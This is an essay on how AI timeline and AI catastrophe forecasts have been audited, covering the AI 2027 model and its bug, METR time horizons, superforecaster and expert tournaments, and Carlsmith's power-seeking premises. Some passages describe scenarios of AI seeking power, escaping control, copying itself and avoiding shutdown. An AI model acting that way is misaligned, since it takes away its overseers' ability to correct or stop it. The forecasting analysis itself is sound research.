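Green and colleagues say that people confuse forecasting with deciding. They think forecasters should give unbiased estimates of how likely each outcome is and what each course of action would do, and decision-makers should then weigh the benefits and drawbacks. They are right, because if forecasters exaggerate a danger to be safe and a government then adds its own safety margin, the same caution is counted twice.

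They also reject the precautionary principle, which they describe as the view that people should act now because a catastrophe is possible. They argue that extreme warming and extreme cooling could both be disastrous, so the principle would require action against both. This is a good argument against acting on every imaginable disaster, but it doesn't apply when a forecaster has grounds to think one disaster is much more likely than the other.

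Their own method, weighing costs and benefits, can justify a lot of precaution. Suppose AI models would become dangerous at ten times their present level on some measure, and a safeguard would cost $1 billion, take 18 months to build and prevent $50 billion of harm. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that models will reach that level within two years. They probably won't, but the expected harm is $10 billion, so the safeguard is worth building, as it would be at any probability above 2%. A decision-maker who hears only "probably not within two years" can't tell whether the probability is above that threshold.

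It is unclear whether the Golden Rule makes such probabilities more accurate. Goodwin (2015), in *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, called for research on how far the guidelines apply to probabilities and ranges, and Green and colleagues agreed that this was sensible. Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, raised the importance of highly improbable events. Green and colleagues replied that decision-makers shouldn't adjust forecasts based on their opinions about unusual events, because such adjustments usually make forecasts less accurate. Much of the evidence for this comes from routine business forecasts. In one study of medicine sales, experts' adjustments made the forecasts worse in 57% of 194 combinations of country and product type. Sales managers soon learn whether their adjustments helped, but nobody has that kind of record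 for AI catastrophes.

It is also unclear what a conservative probability would be. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and an auditor wants a more conservative figure. Such a catastrophe has never happened, so moving the estimate toward the past frequency makes it smaller. Moving it toward 50%, which some people use to express complete ignorance about a yes-or-no question, makes it larger.

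## What have outside audits of AI timeline forecasts found?

The first systematic audit of AI timelines sorted 95 predictions by general criteria and found little reason to trust any of them. The most detailed audit so far examined a single model, the one behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and found a programming error that had made one median date nine months too early. Together with other corrections, fixing it moved the date more than two years later. AI progress since then has fitted the original date better than the corrected one, though neither date has arrived.

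### Sorting predictions by type

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (not the J. Scott Armstrong of the climate audit) and Kaj Sotala published *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. They started from 257 published statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

They classified each prediction by its method, as a causal model, a trend extended without causes, a comparison with similar past cases, a philosophical argument, or bare judgement. For bare judgement, they also asked whether experts tend to be good at that kind of task, using conditions listed by the psychologist James Shanteau. Experts do well when they get quick feedback, face the same problem repeatedly, can break it into parts, and agree on what they are looking at. Someone who forecasts human-level AI has almost none of these advantages. Shanteau's list is also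 a generic checklist, but it rates the task rather than the document.

The predictions looked as bad as the scheme implied. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Recent predictions resembled old ones that had already failed, and expert predictions resembled those of non-experts.

The comparison of experts with non-experts apparently rested on a spreadsheet mistake. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, pointed out that the published data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column called "expert authority", which recorded how a person had arrived at a date, so an AI researcher who built a model would have counted as a non-expert. The column marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, the same numbers the paper gave for experts and non-experts, and Sotala agreed that this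 was probably the explanation. When AI Impacts sorted people by their field, the groups differed. For example, researchers who worked on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. Grace could find the mistake because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data.

A 2014 paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, applied the scheme to five cases in more depth. One was Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book of predictions. Volunteers rated a little over 40% of its claims about 2009 as true or weakly true, while Kurzweil put the figure at 86%. Another was a 1965 attack on AI research by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, which held up better than the researchers' hopes. The three concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. The second finding is a reason to prefer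 forecasts like the one in *AI 2027*, which came with 300 lines of code.

### The AI 2027 model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI companies might automate their own research during 2027 and soon lose control of the resulting AI. In the scenario, a company has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland recalled in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

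Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were the main forecasters behind the timeline model. Its simpler version extends METR's measurements of time horizons, the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) that an AI completes at a stated success rate, in this case 80%. The calculation has four steps:

- Start from 15 minutes, the horizon of the best model in early 2025.
- Choose a curve for its growth.
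- Find when the curve reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need, which Lifland put at 10 years and Jurkovic at a month and a half, and add a few months for making the AI cheap and fast.
- Shorten the result, because better AI will speed up AI research along the way.

A computer repeats this many times with inputs drawn at random from the forecasters' ranges, and the spread of results is the forecast. The forecasters preferred a more complex version, which started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and added estimates of the remaining gaps between doing well on the benchmark and doing the real job.

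### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Titotal, who claimed some familiarity with AI but no expertise, mainly disputed the model's curve.

The forecasters gave roughly equal weight, 40 to 45% each, to two kinds of growth. In one, the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months. In the other, which they called superexponential, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. The forecasters had described this in words, and titotal worked out the formula. The time needed for *n* doublings is

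4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a starting value of 15 minutes doubles about 7.2 times in 24 months (solving 0.9ⁿ = 1 − 24/45 for *n*) and reaches about 38 hours. Under a plain exponential, where every doubling takes 4.5 months, it doubles only 5.3 times and reaches 10 hours.

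0.9ⁿ stays above zero however large *n* gets, so any number of doublings takes less than 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at month 45, around the start of 2029. The table leaves out the extra speed-up from AI research and counts 167 working hours to a month.

| Months from the start | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
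| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 years |
| 42 | 1 month | 6,800 years |
| 45 | 1.5 months | infinite |

The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula for month 45. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The required horizon also has little effect on the disputed curve. Lifland's was 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which adds less than 8 months on that curve, compared with 28 on the plain exponential.

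The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last does matter. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15%, after 30. The forecasters gave the first doubling time a range of 2.5 to 9 months but used exactly 10% for the reduction in every run. Lifland added a range for the reduction in an update published just before the critique.

The forecasters gave weak reasons for the curve. They suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy for an AI as going from one hour to one week. Titotal confirmed that this matched the curve's 10% reduction per doubling (each step is about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is roughly a half) but doubted the premise, because AI learns from examples and long projects provide far fewer of them. The forecasters also argued that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them.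 Titotal showed that this counts against the curve, because if early models sat unreleased for months, true progress was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to delete the argument.

METR had published only 11 data points, too few to choose between curves. Titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each and could hardly tell the fits apart, yet for 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With some freedom to ignore points that didn't fit, titotal drew six curves that put a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

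### Reading the code

Titotal also ran the model backward from 2025, which the forecasters had not done. This implied that help from AI had made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of that speedup was 3 to 30%. Titotal blamed the discrepancy on an unjustified equation in the model.

Other problems were found only because the code was public. In the preferred version of the model, the forecasters had fitted a curve to scores on the research benchmark to estimate when AI would match the best human experts, but the simulation never used it. Instead, it used a range of dates that each forecaster had typed in, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the curve's 80% range. Titotal at first called the write-up false for omitting the typed-in dates, then found them in one of its tables and apologized, but maintained that the write-up would still mislead readers.

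The graph the authors shared most widely didn't come from the model. Its caption described each doubling as getting 15% easier, rather than the model's 10%. The graph also left out the two oldest AI systems in METR's data, which would have made the fit look worse. Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, had welcomed new measurements that fell on this curve as support for the prediction.

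### The authors' response

Late in 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traced the failed backcast to a bug. The model interpolated how much AI speeds up research between the present (1.1 times) and the arrival of a superhuman coder (8.5 times, by Lifland's estimate). At the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is about 3.1. Lifland had intended to take the geometric mean of the *gains*, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives about 1.9. The mistake made the modeled research speed up too early. When the model was run backward, the mistake also produced values below 1, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed researchers down.

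Fixing the bug moved the median later by nine months. All the fixes together, including those prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own, moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The team paid each critic $500 under its advertised bounty for finding mistakes. It also dropped the research benchmark from its next model and conceded that it would have found the bug by trying a backcast before publishing.

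The forecasters defended the disputed curve and wrote that they should have given it more than a 45% probability. Their main argument comes from the definition of a time horizon, the task length at which an AI's success rate drops below 80%. Suppose an AI is better than people at tasks of every length and succeeds at least 80% of the time on all of them. Its horizon is then infinite. If such an AI is possible, the horizon has to go from hours to infinity in a finite time, which no plain exponential can do. METR's researchers had made the same argument in their original paper.

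Titotal found infinite horizons absurd because they seemed to require an AI to do tasks that would take a person forever. The forecasters' position is stronger, since the definition compares the AI with people and doesn't require it to finish any infinite task. But their argument shows only that growth must depart from an exponential at some point, and they thought it could conceivably stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. Lifland estimated how much harder some doublings were than others, without looking at what his answers implied. They implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last at horizons of hours to weeks, and about 30% easier at weeks to years. He called these rough intuitions, and the next model used 8%.

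They also replied to the nanosecond experiment, arguing that an AI with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling too. That's a fair reply, but the date still depends on how quickly the doublings get shorter, which nobody has measured.

The authors' broader defence was that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, such as whether to start law school, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. Titotal thought it wiser to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The two positions partly overlap, because a plan that works under extreme uncertainty has to work if AI arrives soon.

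### What a checklist would have caught

| Finding | Would a generic checklist raise it? | What it took to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had run a backcast | Yes | Running the model on past dates |
| The 10% had no range | Yes | Algebra, to see how much it mattered |
| Too many inputs for 11 data points | Yes | Fitting rival curves |
| The research speed-up came too early | No | The code, and its author's intentions |
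| The simulation ignored the benchmark curve | No | The code |
| The public graph wasn't the model's output | No | The code, and the authors' confirmation |
| Horizons might grow faster than exponentially | No | Knowledge of AI and of the measure |

A generic checklist would have done fairly well here. An auditor who knew nothing about AI could have asked for a backcast, and the authors say that doing one would have led them to the bug. Asking for a range on every input would have drawn attention to the 10%. (A rule in favour of conservative forecasts would have counted against the disputed curve, but also against the plain exponential.)

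But these would have been three entries in a list of violations, many of which made no difference. For example, the starting horizon had no range either, and the authors think adding one would hardly change the result. Only someone who ran the corrected code could tell readers that the original date was nine months too early.

A checklist item for backcasting could even have misled an auditor. Before the fix, the plain exponential matched the old data reasonably well, but only because the bug slowed down past progress, which hid that the curve doubled faster than horizons had historically. After the fix, the exponential fitted the earliest points worse, and the disputed curve, which had fitted badly, fitted well. The authors attributed that good fit largely to luck.

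Titotal's background suited most of this work, because finding a mismatch between a document and its code requires programming skill rather than expertise in AI. It helped less with the dispute over the shape of the curve, which was about what makes long projects hard and whether they will be hard for AI for the same reasons.

### What a time horizon measures

Some of the model's weaknesses were in the data, where neither a checklist nor the code would reveal them. In January 2026, a researcher who worked on the time-horizon measurements listed their limits in a note for METR. A five-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time at self-contained tasks that take a skilled person five hours. It doesn't mean that the AI can work alone for five hours, or that a company can hand over every task shorter than that.

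The measurements are also imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Estimates for earlier models had a margin of error of about a factor of two in either direction. After a year, the disputed curve reaches 1.9 hours and the plain exponential reaches 1.6. That difference is smaller than the margin of error, so the first year of data couldn't have shown which was right.

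*AI 2027* used horizons at 80% success. METR fits a curve with two adjustable numbers to each AI's results and reads both the 50% and 80% horizons off it, so an AI that gets better at the hardest tasks can end up with a *lower* 80% horizon. The note calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought". Measuring 99% reliability would take around 300 very varied tasks at each length, but the original study had about 170 tasks in all.

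Horizons also vary between kinds of work. They are similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. Even within software, they depend on the success rate required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would reach horizons of years or decades at 50% success on programming jobs that are easy to check, but something more like hours or days at 90% success.

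A horizon of several years is harder still to interpret. People do projects that long in teams, with feedback from managers, and METR's tasks involve neither. So when Lifland chose 10 years and Jurkovic chose a month and a half, no measurement could settle the difference. METR's note adds that one number in the project's newer model, for how much easier each doubling gets, can move the forecast arrival of fully automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The note's author still stood by the long-run trend of a doubling every six or seven months, because a twofold error matters little when horizons have grown several thousandfold.

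### The forecasts since then

The forecasting model's starting rate of growth looked about right at first. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time in 2025 at around 135 days (4.4 months), compared with about 210 days historically. The AI Futures Project got more mixed results from GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. The doubling time was seven months when measured from the release of the AI that had set the 15-minute starting point. The project calculated a doubling time of about four months from the forecasting model's publication in April, but it counted 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August instead of 4.2. The correct figure is 5.3 months, which is between the slow historical trend and the fast recent one.

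*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, found the AI 2027 scenario about a month ahead of reality, though the scenario's predictions for that summer were only a few months old. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario more harshly. They estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75%. The scenario had expected scores on a coding benchmark to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the prediction.

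Titotal was right that the graph misrepresented the model, but the graph made the forecast look less accurate than it was. When the forecast was graded, time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. The forecasters had by then found a separate bug in the graph, which made the curve rise too steeply in 2025. Anyone who took the curve for the forecast would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule.

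During 2026 the evidence moved toward earlier dates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had predicted in January that the longest time horizon at 50% success would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 because it was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone, slightly easier than the superhuman coder, is reached when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to code. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by many people and found that those who had expected too much were mostly the heads of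 AI companies.

The forecasters then stopped relying mainly on time horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses", including the two titotal had stressed: nobody knew which horizon a fully automated coder would need, or how sharply the curve would bend. They now preferred to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up software engineers, and also tried extending the trend in AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is some reassurance, though the same people chose the inputs for all three.

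Much of the forecast rests on judgments outside any model, which auditing the code can't test. When the preferred version of the 2025 model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, Lifland expected one in 2030 because he suspected the model had mistakes he hadn't found. In August the AI Futures Project reported that he thought 2030 looked more right. In a comment on the project's blog, one of its forecasters guessed that the largest consideration outside the model separating Lifland's dates from Kokotajlo's was a "pure vibes-level difference".

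Three months later the forecasts changed sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. The chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their August model. The forecasters all now expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than a superhuman coder, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028.

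Outsiders agreed with the direction of the change more than with its size. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, saw strong evidence for shorter timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had measured the automation of AI research, and that this doesn't show the resulting AI would soon master every other kind of work. The objection is sound for the forecast about white-collar work but hardly affects the forecast dates for coding.

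The evidence at the end of 2026 favours August 2027 over November 2029, but it consists mostly of the judgments of forecasters who have changed their minds before. If they are right this time, titotal's correction will have improved the model but made its predicted date less accurate. That can happen when errors offset each other. The bug exaggerated how early AI would speed up research, and the later model, without the bug, underestimated the speed-up that METR reported.

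One of the probabilities can be scored at the end of 2027. If a superhuman coder has arrived by then, the original 55% estimate will have a squared error of 0.20 and the corrected 30% estimate will have a squared error of 0.49. If not, the errors will be 0.30 and 0.09, respectively.

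## Can generalist forecasters check experts' estimates of AI catastrophe?

Estimates of AI catastrophe are almost entirely unaided expert opinion, which Green and Armstrong thought had no value for forecasting anything complex and uncertain. On that view, nobody would need a checklist to reject the estimates. A less drastic check is to ask the same questions of people with good forecasting records but no special knowledge of AI. In 2022, such people thought AI catastrophe was much less likely than AI experts did. They were also worse than the experts at predicting AI's progress, and neither group's record shows whose estimate of the danger is right.

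### What Tetlock measured

The best-known evidence against expert forecasts is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which the climate auditors relied on. In it, the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied more than 82,000 forecasts by 284 experts. The experts typically gave probabilities that some quantity would stay about the same, rise or fall. Tetlock checked whether outcomes they rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time, and whether they gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't.

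The experts in Tetlock's study forecast poorly. About 15% of the outcomes they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain didn't. Specialists forecast their own subject hardly better than well-read outsiders did, and simple rules that extended past trends beat both. But the experts did beat students who had read only a short briefing, and experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one. Tetlock's results therefore don't support a claim as strong as "no value."

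His results are also hard to apply to AI catastrophe. The simple rules extended past trends, and because humans have never gone extinct, such rules would forecast zero risk of extinction from every new technology, however dangerous. Estimating the risk of extinction from AI also requires knowledge of several subjects. A machine-learning researcher should know more than a newspaper columnist about how fast AI will improve, but perhaps no more about how armies and governments would respond.

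Tetlock's team later identified "superforecasters", generalists with unusually accurate records, in tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. People often repeat that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret reports, but that comparison doesn't show that they beat experts on the experts' own subjects. Analysts tend to specialize, and the questions covered the whole world, so an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing the price of the rouble.

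### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Tetlock helped organize, brought generalist forecasters and experts together from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or threats to humanity in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams. The organizers gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

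Nobody can pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for distant questions the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. Those who did this best also tended to give lower estimates of the danger. That would favor the lower estimates if people who predict opinions well also predict events well, but nobody knows whether they do over such long periods. The superforecasters did better because they were good at predicting each other, which may only mean that they knew each other's views.

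The table gives the median estimates of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Extinction" here includes a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| By 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| By 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The two groups were closer on catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the AI experts put it at 12%.

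Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of debate hardly moved either side. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions where no result would ever embarrass them. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The overestimate suggests some bias. The difference between short-run and long-run forecasts is weaker evidence, because anyone who thinks that only far more capable AI could kill everybody will expect little danger soon and much more later.

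The debate was also a poor test of persuasion. One superforecaster complained that it covered 59 questions instead of concentrating on the few that divided the participants. Another participant recalled that only about a third of the group joined the discussion.

Selection may explain part of the gap. Forty-two percent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. People who fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers, so the experts' agreement is partly a result of who chose the job. The briefing material may also have mattered. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

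Different expectations about AI's progress explain some of the rest. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters assumed that by 2070 there would be cheap AI able to replace human labour completely. Their median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, up from the 0.225% that the same people had given during the tournament. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. So even when both groups assumed very capable AI, the experts' estimate was still six times as high, compared with nine times before. (The later question asked about extinction without mentioning the cause, which may have raised both figures a little.)

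### What has come true so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
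| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But these four results are closer to one test than to four, because anything that made AI improve faster than expected would have raised all the scores together.

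The superforecasters were less wrong about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and this happened to be right for AI. Their results on the AI questions alone are not enough to conclude that they are better forecasters.

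Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, the typical forecaster in either group did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that continued to change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but it didn't beat the trend forecast.

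The institute had hoped that short-run results would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but so far they don't. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-run risks. The participants were probably too similar in skill, and the questions too few, for a modest link to show up. Short-run and long-run forecasting also differ, since someone can predict an AI's exam scores well and still have no idea whether a more capable AI would turn on people, or whether people could stop it.

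The results do give a reason to adjust one part of the superforecasters' reasoning. In 2022 many of them suspected that AI was going through another round of hype, and they have turned out to be too sceptical about its progress. A reader who now assumes that AI will be able to replace human labour by 2070 can correct for this by using the superforecasters' own estimate for that case, which is 1% rather than 0.225%. That is a big increase, but still well below the AI experts' estimate.

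More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the experts gave a 9% chance.

### The two groups on AI progress in 2026

The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it has surveyed repeatedly since 2025. Its superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than its experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap.

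Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030.

Both groups may still have been too cautious. They were asked for the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. The experts forecast 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5 hours, but METR had already published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

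The next survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about catastrophe in two different futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' median probabilities that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period:

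| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Asking the question this way separates two disagreements that a single estimate would combine: how fast AI will progress, and how dangerous each future would be. A reader who thinks the two futures equally likely, and ignores everything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. A reader who is sure of rapid progress would put it at 10%, even if both agreed on how dangerous each future was.

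The survey also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters thought this more likely than the experts did, at 70% to 62%, so they don't give low numbers to everything alarming. Both groups thought that if it happens, there is a one in four chance of it happening by 2031, which makes the overall chance by then about 18% for the superforecasters and 16% for the experts. Those figures are easier to check than an extinction forecast, but they are so close that the result will hardly favour either group. Whether a disaster with 50 deaths happens is also weak evidence about the chance of one with 800 million.

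### Checking an estimate premise by premise

An outsider who doubts an expert's number can ask which step of the reasoning produces it. Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, had made this easy in a 2021 report on whether AI might seek power and end in existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them. Open Philanthropy then backed a $231,000 contract for superforecasters to review it. Their combined answers, from May 2023, were:

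| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power than versions that do but look useful | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power, with damage of over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
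| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' total was lower than Carlsmith's, even though they thought it about twice as likely that the first three premises would all hold (42% against 21%). It was lower almost entirely because they thought people would stop a power-seeking AI before it did enormous damage, or at least before it took over. A checklist audit of Carlsmith's report couldn't have found this difference, because it would have rated how he made his estimate without asking anyone else for one.

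The last premise is a strange thing to ask forecasters about, because whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on what one thinks a good future is. A record of predicting elections doesn't help with that. Yet the superforecasters' estimate for this premise alone makes their total less than half what it would have been with Carlsmith's 95%.

The superforecasters' total of 1% also needs explaining, because their six figures multiply to 0.2%. Taking the median answer to each question separately can produce this kind of gap. Suppose three people rate two premises at 10% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 90% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%, but the three people's own totals are 1%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Some reviewers may also have thought the product was too low and raised it.

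Splitting a claim into many steps can lower the estimated probability, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. Six premises at 60% each give a total under 5%, whatever the subject. If the steps depend on a common cause and the forecaster doesn't raise the later probabilities enough to allow for it, the product will be too low. The method is therefore more reliable for finding where two people disagree than for estimating the total.

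Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response. He hadn't found the reviewers' written arguments persuasive, and wasn't sure how far to defer to their numbers on such long-run questions without better arguments.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

The tournament did not settle whether the two sides disagreed because they hadn't listened to each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer attempt to find out, for which the institute recruited 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were domain experts worried about AI, whom the organizers found through Open Philanthropy's staff and effective altruists. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

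At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

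The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. There is a useful constraint on how much a question can do this. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who now says 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant will say 6.2%, and if it doesn't, 29.7%:

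0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

So this person doesn't expect an event that would greatly reassure them, because if they did, they should already be less worried. If the event doesn't happen, their estimate would rise only a little.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if an AI could do this, and the concerned group would worry less if years of AI progress passed without it. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned person, learning the answer should narrow the gap by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement will therefore probably remain, whatever people learn by 2030.

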